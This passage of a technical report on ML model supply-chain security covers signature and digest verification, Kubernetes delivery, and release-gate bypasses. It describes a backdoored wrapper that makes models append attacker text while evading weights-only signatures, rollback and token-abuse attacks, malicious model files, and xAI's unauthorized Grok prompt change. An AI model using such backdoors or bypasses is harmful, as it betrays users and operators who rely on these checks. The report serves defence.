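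The attack is conjunctive because it needs both the wrapper and the metadata. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The metadata contains a digest of the marker that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and an ordinary digest of the wrapper. After the model produces an answer, the wrapper recomputes both digests. If both match the metadata, it adds the attacker's text to the answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. A reviewer who opens only the metadata sees two meaningless strings, and a scanner that reads only the wrapper can't determine whether the condition will ever hold.

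For safety, the researchers used a visible banner as the added text. It appeared in 91% to 100% of answers on the five models in their main test. The underlying answers barely changed; for example, accuracy on a film-review classification test fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. A release gate that extracts the final answer and checks only the score would have passed the altered system. The researchers also put a demonstration on Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site's automated checks raised a warning.

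Arif and colleagues then tried several defences, including a signature that covered the weights but not the wrapper or metadata. The banner still appeared in 75% to 82% of answers. They attribute values below 100% to how the system displays, parses or filters the answers. Signing the weights shouldn't change how the wrapper behaves, so the drop probably isn't a benefit of partial signing. Their yes-or-no comparison is more informative. In it, partial signing doesn't block the mechanism, but signing the whole bundle does, provided that the server checks the signature when the model runs, because the altered files no longer match. This second result follows from how digests work and didn't need an experiment.

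The attack is less practical than the percentages suggest. The secret key must be on the machine where the wrapper runs, so the attacker needs a way to put it there. An attacker who can already change the wrapper could instead make a much simpler edit. That edit would be easier to spot by reading the files, but it would get past a weights-only signature just as well.

The researchers also propose a filter that compares the running wrapper with a trusted digest and logs the result with each answer. It ignores comments and spacing so that harmless reformatting doesn't stop the service. Ignoring spacing is risky for a wrapper written in Python, where indentation determines which lines a condition controls. Moving one line to the left can change what the program does, but the filter could treat the two versions as identical. A manifest of exact bytes avoids this problem, but Aldine has to sign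 a new one even after someone removes a stray space.

### Exact bytes or a trusted signer

Digest pinning restricts a server to one particular set of files, while signature verification lets it accept any files signed by a particular signer. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains why a company may want both. He is a software engineer who contributes to KServe, an open-source platform for running models.

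A model is usually a directory of files, so he suggests pinning the manifest that lists them. Aldine can put the manifest's digest in its server configuration, and that one string then pins all eleven files.

| | Digest pinning | Signature verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the server knows in advance | The manifest's digest | Whose signature to accept |
| What a successful check establishes | These are exactly the files that someone pinned | The expected signer vouched for these files |
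| Work for each new release | Someone has to update the pin | None on the server |
| What it misses | A bad release that someone pinned by mistake | An old or different model that the same signer once signed |

The last row matters most when an attacker controls the storage. Suppose version 13 of Tern 2 had a flaw that revealed parts of its system instructions, and Aldine fixed it in version 14. The attacker restores the version 13 files with their original signature. Because the signature is genuine, a server that checks only the signer loads the flawed model, while a server with a pin for version 14 rejects it.

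Signature verification can catch this if the signed statement includes the model's name and version and the server checks both. Kliukovkin's design works this way when a version is available, but how to guarantee that a model is recent remains an open question.

Pinning has the opposite problem, because a pin doesn't identify who made the files. If an Aldine customer copies the digest from a web page that an attacker has edited, the server will accept only the attacker's model. Anyone who can change the server's configuration can also change the pin.

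A company can verify the signature when it chooses a version, then pin that version by its digest. For container images, the upgrade checklist in LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* lists the steps as verifying the signature on the new image, testing the image, updating the pinned reference, and then deploying. Later changes to the tag or the storage can't affect what runs, and nobody has to trust a digest from an unknown source.

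### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Companies that exchange models need to agree on a format for signed manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others developed. It works with any type of model file, and one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

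An OMS signature is a separate file stored beside the model, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. The signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the next layer, an envelope, holds the manifest and the signature together so that they don't need separate files. The outer layer, called a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate or public key.

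The format also allows optional notes. Maruseac and colleagues expect later versions to use them for information such as training data sources, the hardware used and the model version. Recording the model version would help against the rollback attack on Tern 2.

Publishers can sign model files with an ordinary private key, with a certificate from their company's own system, or without a stored key. The open-source tool *model-signing 1.1.1* also works with hardware devices that hold the key. A stored key is simple and works in networks without internet access, but anyone who steals it can sign as the publisher until customers stop accepting that key.

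### Signing without a stored key

Keyless signing still uses a key, but the key exists only for one signing. It relies on the same kind of identity token as trusted publishing. For Aldine, signing a release would work as follows:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token that names the repository, workflow and branch. A person signing by hand would log in through a browser instead.
2. The signing tool creates a new private key and the matching public key.
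3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service, checks the identity token and issues a short-lived certificate. The certificate ties the public key to the workflow's identity.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Rekor, a public log, records the signature and the time.
6. The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and log record in the bundle beside the model.

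A customer may check the model months after the certificate has expired, but the log record shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. The customer's tool checks that record, the certificate and the signature, and then compares the files with the manifest. It also needs genuine copies of Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key, which Sigstore distributes through a separate system for secure updates.

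Anyone with an account at a supported identity provider can get a certificate this way, so the customer's tool has to check for Aldine's exact identity, which might be the workflow release.yml on the main branch of the repository aldine/tern-release. If the customer accepts any workflow in that repository, a test job that runs strangers' code might be able to produce an acceptable signature. If she accepts any branch, a developer could edit the workflow on an unreviewed branch and sign from there. A pattern that matches any name containing "aldine/tern" would also accept a stranger's repository called notaldine/tern-copy. LiteLLM warns its users against loose patterns for this reason and gives them the full name of its release workflow, including the branch.

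The customer also has to specify the identity provider, because two providers might each vouch for the same email address, and one of them might not check who owns it.

A list of accepted signers should be short too. The Kubernetes policy that LiteLLM provides accepts an image if any one listed signer signed it. LiteLLM switched to keyless signing on November 15, 2026, so customers who still run older images need its previous public key on the list. LiteLLM tells them to remove that key once they have upgraded everything, because while it is listed, anyone who holds the matching private key can sign an image that passes.

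Keyless signing removes the stored key, but attackers can still target the identity. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as proof that the requester owns the identity. Malicious code inside a release job, like the code that ran at TanStack, can request such a token and use it to get a genuine certificate. This is visible afterwards in the public log, but someone has to check it. Aldine could set up an alert for every signature under its name and compare each one with its list of releases.

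### Where the check has to run

A signature check protects a server only if it happens before the server loads the model and covers the same copy the server loads. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers on a group of machines. When someone asks Kubernetes to start a program, it can run a check, known as admission control, which can reject a container image that lacks the right signature.

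Admission control works for images because the request names them. If the request includes the image's digest, the check and the later download refer to the same bytes. For models, the request often contains only a storage address, and a helper program downloads the files from that address after admission control has finished, so the files themselves are not checked.

Kliukovkin compared the four ways in which KServe can deliver a model.

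| How the model arrives | What fetches it | Can admission control tie the request to the files? | Does the machine keep a copy for the next start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a container image that runs beside the server | The container software | Yes | Yes |
| In a container image that the server opens as a read-only folder | Kubernetes | Yes | Yes |
| In a container image that KServe's helper downloads | KServe's helper | No | No |
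| As loose files from cloud storage or a model hub | KServe's helper | No | No |

A model in a container image can be checked in advance if Kubernetes fetches the image, but not if the helper does, as in the third row. Even in the first two rows, the model can be checked in advance only if the request uses a digest, and in the second row, current checking tools need extra configuration to find the image.

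Loose files are the usual arrangement, according to Kliukovkin. For these, the helper that downloads them has to compare the digests. Even if an admission check looked up the address and approved the current digest, someone could replace the files before the helper downloaded them.

### The cost of checking 140 gigabytes

Computing digests takes time, which matters when a company needs extra servers quickly during a rush of customers. Kliukovkin measured the delay with files of 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes, about the size of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. The largest file is the size of the original Tern 2. He compared a plain download with one that computed the digest as the data arrived and one that reread the finished file to compute it.

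| Size | Download only | Digest during download | Digest in a separate pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 1.4 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds (+7.0%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds (+53.4%) |

For the two larger sizes, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the total time. The processor can compute a digest much faster than the data arrives, so it finishes almost as soon as the download does. The 2-gigabyte runs were too short and variable to draw firm conclusions from.

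The separate pass added almost 20 minutes for the largest file, which was 140 gigabytes. The test machine had only 32 gigabytes of memory, so it had to read the whole file from disk again. Its disk was rated at 125 mebibytes per second, and reading 140 gigabytes at that speed takes about 18 minutes. The 53% is therefore largely a result of that disk, and a company with faster storage would lose less time. Checking during the download avoids the second read, so its advantage doesn't depend on the disk in the same way.

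The test used a single machine with nearby storage, and most of each file was random data. This setup is reasonable for measuring delivery, but it leaves out the time a real language model needs to start. The figures also cover only the digests. Verifying the signature takes additional time, which he hadn't yet measured but which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

Packaging the model as a container image slows the first start but speeds up later ones. With the read-only folder, the 140-gigabyte model took about 76 minutes to start the first time, roughly twice as long as with loose files. Later starts on the same machine took under 12 seconds because the files were already there, while loose files took another 41 minutes. A company that often restarts models on the same machines would save time and could also check images at admission.

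### What can change after the check

For loose files, Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's helper verify digests and OMS signatures before passing the model to the server. In July 2026 this design was under community review. KServe had not adopted it, and he said it might change. KServe had already merged his code for the read-only folder.

In the proposed enforcement mode, a model does not start if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the verification program. If models could start without a signature, an attacker who controls the storage could defeat the check by deleting the signature file. This design lets the same attacker prevent new servers from starting by damaging a file, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A second mode only reports failures. He intends it for a limited period while a company signs its existing models, and says it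 provides no integrity guarantee.

The design doesn't protect the files between the check and their use. The helper verifies the files once and puts them in a folder that other containers in the same group can also reach. A malicious container there, or an administrator with permission to run commands inside the group, could change the files before the server reads them. Giving the server read-only access doesn't stop the others from writing. If the server crashes and restarts on its own, the helper doesn't run again, so the server loads whatever is in the folder by then.

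*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) narrows this gap by checking the model in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. A model altered on disk after the download would still fail the check. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking before every use, partly because insiders can tamper with stored models, and they cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

Some systems load weights from storage straight into GPU memory without going through the main processor. A conventional check on the main processor would need an extra copy of the data, which direct loading is meant to avoid. It is also slow, because standard methods compute a digest one block at a time, with each step depending on the previous result. Checking GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds.

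A GPU is fast when it can do thousands of calculations at once, so Gan and Ghodsi used two methods that divide the work. The first is a Merkle tree. With four blocks of data, for example, the GPU computes four digests at the same time, combines them in pairs to make two, and combines those into one final digest. Changing any block changes the final digest. The second method, lattice hashing, adds the blocks' digests together, so the GPU can process the blocks in any order. Each digest also depends on its block's position, so an attacker cannot rearrange the blocks unnoticed.

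The system checked models up to 269 times as fast as the main processor did, and datasets up to 180 times as fast. These are best-case figures for the checking step alone, and starting a server involves many other steps. The system can also produce a digest for each layer of a model. If Aldine retrains only the last few layers of Tern 2 for a customer, the customer can confirm that the other layers are unchanged.

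Sentry assumes that the checking software is trustworthy. It covers only models and datasets, so prompt.json and the serving script still need an ordinary manifest.

### Who signs and who checks

Some large publishers have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. In a separate description of its security process, NVIDIA writes only that it has started signing models in the catalogue and aims eventually to sign all of them. Both statements can be true if the catalogue also contains other companies' models, but a customer should check whether the individual model is signed.

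Google worked with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes it as an experiment. The site confirms the uploader's identity, gets a short-lived certificate and stores the signature with the model, so model authors don't have to learn a new tool.

A signature made at upload shows which account uploaded the files. It can't rule out tampering before upload, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing earlier. The prototype also displays a "signed" status on the hub. Users who rely on that status are trusting the hub, and an intruder who controls the hub could display it beside any file. Users can avoid this risk by downloading the signature and checking it themselves.

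Signature checking is less automatic than signing. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads. But NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that requires the user to install another tool. The checksum comparison can detect a damaged download, but whether it detects a deliberate replacement depends on where the expected checksums come from.

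Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a Sigstore tool that adds the check to Kubernetes. The tool verifies the model before the model server starts, but programs that an administrator hasn't labelled for verification start without it. Kliukovkin wrote in 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models, but enforcement during the download was still manual.

Cloud services also differ in which signatures they can check. As of November 2026, according to LiteLLM, Google Cloud's built-in check for container images could verify signatures only against a stored public key, so it couldn't verify keyless ones. Amazon's cloud didn't check this type of signature at deployment at all. Customers of either can run the check in their own pipeline and then deploy the image by its digest.

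These examples describe tools and default settings. They don't show how many customers verify the models they download, which matters because a signature offers no protection unless someone checks it.

### Safe file formats

A manifest can show that a file is the approved one, but not that it is safe to open. Publishers have moved away from formats that can run code when loaded, such as Python's pickle, towards formats that are supposed to contain only data.

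In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested two systems that promise to load complete models more safely: the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for sharing smaller statistical models. Both describe a model in JSON, a plain text format. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model run any code on the user's machine.

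Text in a model file can be dangerous because the library acts on it. A complete model includes its structure as well as its weights, so the file has to name the components that the library should build. In one attack, the file named a Python function for running system commands as if it were a layer of the model, and Keras looked up the function and called it. Separately, when a user opened a file in an older Keras format, the library ignored the safe-mode setting without a warning.

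The developers of Keras and Skops have released fixes, but users adopt them slowly. The researchers found that Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones.

To test Hugging Face's scans of uploaded models, the researchers uploaded their attacks with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. One scanner relied on the file's extension, so it recognised a malicious pickle file with the usual extension but passed the same file when its name ended in ".skops". The site also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they used a particular feature.

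Such labels influence people. In a small survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, the share worried about malicious code fell from 83% to 15% when the example turned safe mode on.

Formats that hold only weights, such as Safetensors, avoid most of this because the file can't name a function. The user still has to get the code that defines the model's structure. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the file format can't guarantee safe loading. This is another reason for Aldine to put the serving script in the manifest along with the weights. NSA recommends inspecting outside models in a secure, separate environment before using them inside the company.

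### What a valid signature cannot show

Aldine's signature on Tern 2 means that the company's release workflow produced a manifest with certain digests. Neither the signature nor the in-toto layout can reveal whether a malicious library altered the weights before the workflow computed those digests. LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 carried a valid signature because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it.

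A signature on a model file can't rule out a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data. A signed test result can't rule one out either if none of the tests trigger the backdoor.

The Coalition for Secure AI treats a signature as a claim by an identified author, and that claim may be false. If it turns out to be false, customers can stop accepting models signed by that author. For example, if Aldine signed a backdoored model, a customer could block every model with Aldine's signature while Aldine investigated. The public log would help the customer find other releases signed under the same identity, including any that Aldine didn't know about.

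## Temporary bypasses that are never removed

Digest and signature checks protect a release only while they are switched on. When Aldine's malware scanner failed on Tern 2's new file format, an administrator disabled it for a good reason: customers were waiting. But the scanner stayed off, and Tern 3 shipped without a scan even though nobody had decided to skip it.

### What a release gate decides

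A release gate checks an artifact and the evidence about it against a set of rules, then lets the artifact through or stops it. The gate that Tan and colleagues propose takes two bundles of signed claims. Training claims cover how the model was made, including the datasets, training code version and software environment. Release claims cover how to use it safely, including the file format, whether the model needs custom code, security scan results, and the permissions it needs when running.

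The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and records the decision. Quarantine is for artifacts with missing evidence. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the weights in a permitted format. A company with a sandbox can load the model there and block it if it starts unexpected processes or contacts outside servers.

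Quarantine also creates pressure for a bypass, because the file may be safe and the team waiting for it has a deadline. The proposal is a design without results, so nobody knows how many harmless models it would hold up. Tan and colleagues plan to measure this, along with how often people make exceptions to the policy. They don't say who may grant an exception or when it should end.

### Common bypasses

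| Bypass | Why someone allows it | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators exempt from branch rules | Someone has to unblock a stuck change | Code that nobody reviewed |
| Emergency deployment rights | The service is down | A version that skipped its approval |
| Ignored scanner findings | The warning looks like a false alarm | The flaw, and sometimes later flaws in the same file |
| Disabled signature checks | Older models have no signatures | Any file that an attacker puts in storage |
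| Loader settings that permit code execution | A model needs its own code to run | Malicious code inside a model file |
| Reduced approval rules | The usual reviewer is away | A change that only its author has read |

GitHub gives administrators the first two by default. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rules on a protected branch don't apply to administrators unless someone turns on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Administrators can also force deployments past the protection rules by default, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. GitHub (2023) introduced that power as a way to "break glass" in an emergency. Aldine could therefore require a reviewer for every publication, and any administrator, or anyone who steals an administrator's account, could still publish without one.

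Other settings weaken a gate without looking like a bypass. GitHub counts a required check as passed if its job was skipped, so if an engineer sets the scan job to skip files in the new format, a change to those files can merge as though the scan had succeeded. Anyone with write access can also mark a check as passed, unless an administrator has specified which app must report the result. An approval stays valid after the author of a change adds more code, unless the project cancels outdated approvals or requires a new one for the latest code.

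Reduced approval rules are hard to spot because the gate still runs and records an approval. A relaxed approval rule was also involved in LiteLLM's October 2026 compromise.

### Why they last

Usually nobody is responsible for removing a bypass. The administrator who switched off Aldine's scanner had what she needed once Tern 2 shipped, and switching it back on might break the next release. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* cites research in which feature toggles, the switches programmers use to turn unfinished features on and off, were removed sooner when they had an owner. *Wait For It* (2019) cites a similar finding that shortcuts programmers admit to in code comments were often removed by the person who had introduced them. If that person changes teams, the team loses whoever was most likely to remove the shortcut.

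Later work also comes to depend on the bypass. Some companies have a bot that writes version numbers or release notes straight to the protected branch, which the strict GitHub setting prevents. Their administrators therefore leave the setting off, which exempts people as well as the bot. *A bot tool to temporarily disable and re-enable Do not allow bypassing* describes how its developer accidentally pushed to the main branch a few times this way. The tool turns the setting off just before the bot's push and back on afterwards. This greatly shortens the exposure, but the pipeline now needs a credential that can turn off branch protection.

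Nothing visibly fails while a bypass is in place. Until April 2023, GitHub did not notify administrators when a file edit they made on its website bypassed branch protections (GitHub, 2023). Newer tools can have the same fault. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined software that uses AI to look for security flaws. Many analysis engines let developers silence a warning with a comment in the code, and the study found that the AI tools built around these engines reported neither the silenced warnings nor how many there were. A clean report could therefore mean that the code had no flaws or that someone had set the scanner to ignore them.

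The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can get used to a known danger. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather threatened the rubber seals in its boosters. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules, but found from the records that NASA had followed its decision procedure consistently. After problems with the seals on earlier flights, engineers worked on them, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she describes how behaviour that looks deviant to outsiders can become normal inside an organisation.

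Part of this applies to release pipelines. If Aldine ships ten releases with the scanner off and nothing goes wrong, the eleventh will feel safe. Deadlines also encourage teams to leave it off, much like the "culture of production" that Vaughan describes in the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018).

But NASA's engineers knew about the seals and discussed them repeatedly, while nobody makes any further decision about a forgotten bypass. Vaughan's account therefore fits a team that keeps renewing an exception better than one that has forgotten it. Past success is also weaker evidence of safety when there is an attacker. Ten safe flights are at least weak evidence about how seals behave in similar weather, but ten releases without an attack are little evidence that the eleventh will be safe, because an attacker may only just have noticed the gap. Her study explains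 one organisation's decision in hindsight, so we can't use it to estimate how many bypasses a typical company has.

### How many stay open

A short formula called Little's law, from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of bypasses open at any time:

open bypasses = rate of creation × average lifetime

If Aldine creates four bypasses a month and each lasts nine months on average, 36 are typically open at once (4 × 9). If the gate closes every bypass after 14 days (0.46 months), that number falls to about two (4 × 0.46), even if engineers keep creating four a month.

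The average lifetime can be nine months even if the team removes most bypasses promptly. Suppose engineers remove three of every four bypasses after one month and forget the fourth for 33 months. The average is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 33) ÷ 4 = 9 months. At four new bypasses a month, 36 are open at any time, of which three are recent and 33 are forgotten. Reminding everyone to clean up faster could at best eliminate the three recent ones, whereas automatic expiry applies to all 36.

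Little's law describes long-run averages and applies only if removals eventually keep pace with new bypasses. If Aldine creates four bypasses a month and removes three, the backlog grows by 12 a year without leveling off.

*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) provides data to compare with the formula. It tracked every feature toggle added to or removed from the main lists in two large projects, Kubernetes and GitLab. Toggles in both projects are meant to be temporary.

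| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Toggles added per month | 5.85 | 55.52 |
| Average lifetime of removed toggles | 471.6 days | 165.7 days |
| Open toggles predicted by Little's law | 91 | 302 |
| Open toggles observed, on average | 103 | 394 |

The predictions are 12% and 23% too low. One likely reason is that the average lifetimes cover only removed toggles, which leaves out the oldest ones still in place. A company that estimates its backlog from closed exceptions would make the same mistake. The Kubernetes figures are also rougher because programmers sometimes reordered the list, and the count treated the moved toggles as removed and added again.

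The number of toggles had not stabilized in either project. GitLab had removed 88% of the toggles it ever added and Kubernetes had removed 74%, but GitLab still added about 6.5 more toggles a month than it removed.

### How long temporary code survives

None of the available studies measures how long release gates stay bypassed. The closest ones track other things that programmers mean to remove, such as toggles, admitted shortcuts and silenced warnings.

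Tërnava estimated how long toggles last, counting any not yet removed as having lasted at least until the study ended. Half of the toggles in Kubernetes lasted at least 734 days, and half of those in GitLab at least 185. Kubernetes releases a version about once a quarter and GitLab once a month, so a typical toggle lasted about six releases in both. Some of that time is planned, since a Kubernetes feature must pass through several stages before its toggle can be removed.

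Thirty-three open toggles (8 in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab) were older than any toggle their project had removed. One Kubernetes toggle had guarded an experimental feature for over 2,353 days. Kubernetes programmers often write a planned removal version in a comment beside a toggle, but the toggle keeps working after that version ships.

AI software also has plenty of temporary code. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, searched the histories of 159 projects built around large language models for comments that admit a shortcut, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". The median comment survived 553 days, compared with 401 days in older machine-learning projects and 776 days in projects without machine learning. Programmers had removed 49.1% of the comments by the end of the study, but they had removed the first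 admitted shortcut in a file in only 4.2% of files.

These numbers are rough, because 166 (44%) of the 377 detected comments that the researchers read themselves contained no admission of a shortcut. Programmers have no reason to remove an ordinary comment, so such errors probably make shortcuts look longer-lasting than they are. The breakdown by stage is still relevant to releases, since about 30% of the shortcuts concerned deployment and monitoring, the largest share of any stage. Other shortcuts were meant to stay only until someone else acted. For example, "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated" refers to an outside library, and nobody gets a message when that update arrives.

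Older research found shorter lifetimes. *Wait For It* describes earlier work in which the median life of an admitted shortcut was between 18 and 172 days. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) tracked problems that automated tools detect in code, including vulnerabilities, and estimated that a problem had a 23.2% chance of surviving to 100 days. The projects and definitions differ too much to conclude that programmers have become slower to fix such problems. The 2020 study also found that problems that survive the early period tend to remain for a long time.

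Silenced warnings follow the same pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that tell a code checker to ignore a warning. They recorded when each comment appeared and disappeared over up to 1,000 consecutive changes in each of ten Python projects, which gave them 2,146 histories. Programmers either removed a comment fairly soon or kept it for years. One project still had comments from April 2015 in August 2023, even though people had worked on the code throughout. The researchers also examined 23 changes that removed such comments and found that nine had done so by accident during other work.

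About half of the comments in the latest versions (952 of 1,873) no longer silenced anything, usually because the code around them had changed. They can still do harm by hiding new warnings. In 59 cases, a comment later hid warnings that its author had never seen, at least 184 in total. One comment at the top of a file silenced three warnings when it was added and later hid 56 more. On average, 231 days passed between the original comment and the newly hidden warnings, and in 36 of the 59 cases one person added the comment and another made the change that triggered the new warnings.

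In a wider sample of 46 Python projects, the most common of the 7,357 silenced warnings were about coding conventions, such as naming rules, which made up 35.5%. Only 39 of the warnings concerned security. Programmers may treat a security exception more carefully than a complaint about a variable name, so the lifetimes can't be applied directly to security warnings. However, a comment left in place can also hide new problems from security scanners that work the same way.

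### The Grok prompt change

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Editing it can change the chatbot's behaviour in seconds without new weights, so companies need to treat each edit as a release and check it before it goes live. On May 14, 2025, after someone got round that check at the AI company xAI, its chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else.

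In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff who rolled out the change.

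xAI didn't explain how the person got round the review. They might have used a standing exemption like those GitHub gives administrators, or edited the live prompt through a system that the review never covered. The fixes would be different. In the first case, xAI could remove the exemption. In the second, it would have to make the reviewed copy the only one that the live service can load.

Publishing Grok's prompts was a weaker safeguard than it sounded. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised the Nazis. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the behaviour to a July 7 update to an "upstream code path" and said it had since removed "deprecated code", which normally means code that programmers have marked as obsolete but not yet deleted. Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the messages didn't appear anywhere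 in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically when deploying it.

The published prompts were therefore an incomplete record of what Grok was running. The July change may have reached Grok by a route that the prompt review promised in May didn't cover, so the gap doesn't show that the review failed. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), members of Congress asked which of the promised checks the company had put in place.

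### An exception that ends by itself

Aldine can avoid most of these problems by treating each bypass as a small release of its own, with a written record that the gate reads and enforces. For the broken scanner, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Aldine's entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The release engineer, with her team's mailing list as backup | A reminder that reaches nobody |
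| Scope | The malware scan only, for the Tern 2 files with these digests | An unscanned Tern 3 |
| Reason | The scanner can't read the new format | An exception that outlives its cause |
| Second approver | A member of the security team | One person, or one stolen account, opening the gate alone |
| Expiry | 14 days, enforced by the gate | An exception that stays because people forgot it |
| Alert | A message to the security team at each use | Use that nobody expected |
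| Later review | Scan Tern 2 again once the scanner works | Malware that got through and stayed |

An exception's scope matters as much as its expiry date. An exception tied to Tern 2's digests can't cover Tern 3, even if it never expires. Exceptions to branch and approval rules are harder to scope narrowly because those rules apply to changes nobody has written yet, so these exceptions depend more on their expiry date.

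Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, already runs a system of this kind for its experimental settings, called flags. Each flag must have a listed owner, and Chromium notifies the owner when the flag expires. It recommends including a team's mailing list so that nobody misses the message. A permanent flag requires a written reason and approval from the team that manages flags. Permanent exceptions are sometimes justified, and a short list of approved ones is much easier to review than many temporary ones that were never removed.

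Expiry shortens the lifetime of bypasses in Little's law. A company can also create fewer bypasses by fixing gates that stop too many harmless releases. Hu and colleagues collected reasons for ignoring 446 warnings and found that 34.4% of the reasons were false alarms and 21.1% were badly configured checkers. All of the configuration cases came from students' JavaScript projects, so that share may be lower among professionals. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) also found that false alarms account for only a minority of silenced warnings, and that many of the rest were silenced to put off work on the code. Better scanners would therefore remove some of the demand for exceptions, but a good part of it comes from people who accept that the warning is right and don't want to deal with it now.

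Some programmers use a stricter rule for toggles, which Tërnava calls "one-in-one-out". Anyone who adds a toggle has to remove an old one first. The same rule for bypasses would limit how many are open at once, however long each one lasts. But it would also force an engineer in the middle of an outage to find and close an old bypass before adding a new one.

### When expiry blocks an urgent repair

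Suppose Aldine learns on a Saturday night that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its serving program. The repaired version is ready, but the container image scanner is broken, and the exception that let images skip the scan expired on Friday. If the gate blocks every unscanned image, the vulnerable version stays online all weekend, which is more dangerous than releasing the repaired version without a scan.

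A grace period would help with forgotten deadlines. Chromium sets its flags to expire at numbered versions, called milestones. If the current milestone is 150, a flag set to expire at 149 or 148 is off by default, but users can temporarily switch it back on. A flag set to expire at 147 or earlier is off for good. People who rely on a flag therefore learn that it is being removed while they can still restore it. Aldine could similarly let the owner extend an expired exception once, for three days, with an alert. But the stakes are lower for Chromium, where the worst result is usually that someone loses a browser setting.

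For a real emergency, Aldine needs a quick way to get a new exception instead of an old one that is still open. Several existing designs offer this:

| Design | Can the Saturday repair go out? | Does a second person have to agree? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's default exemption from branch rules | Yes | No | It doesn't, unless someone changes the setting |
| GitHub's forced deployment | Yes | No | The waiting jobs go ahead, but the power to force others remains |
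| Google's emergency override for Kubernetes | Yes | No | Someone has to remove a label by hand |
| GitHub's required reviewers, without the administrator exemption | Yes, if one reviewer is awake | Yes, if self-review is off | The approval covers that job |

Google's emergency bypass leaves the best audit trail. On Cloud Run, its service for running containers, an engineer whose image breaks the company's policy can press a button labelled "Breakglass" and type a justification. Google Cloud records the event in its audit logs. The engineer could release an urgent repair within minutes, but an intruder who had taken over the engineer's account could release a malicious image just as quickly by typing "urgent fix" as the justification. The log helps only if an alert reaches someone else straight away.

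In Kubernetes, an emergency bypass can become permanent. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, an engineer bypasses the policy by adding a label to the file that describes the program she wants to start, and has to remove the label afterwards. If she forgets, every later start from that file can also skip the policy. Google no longer recommends an older form of the label, but it still works because removing it would break existing files.

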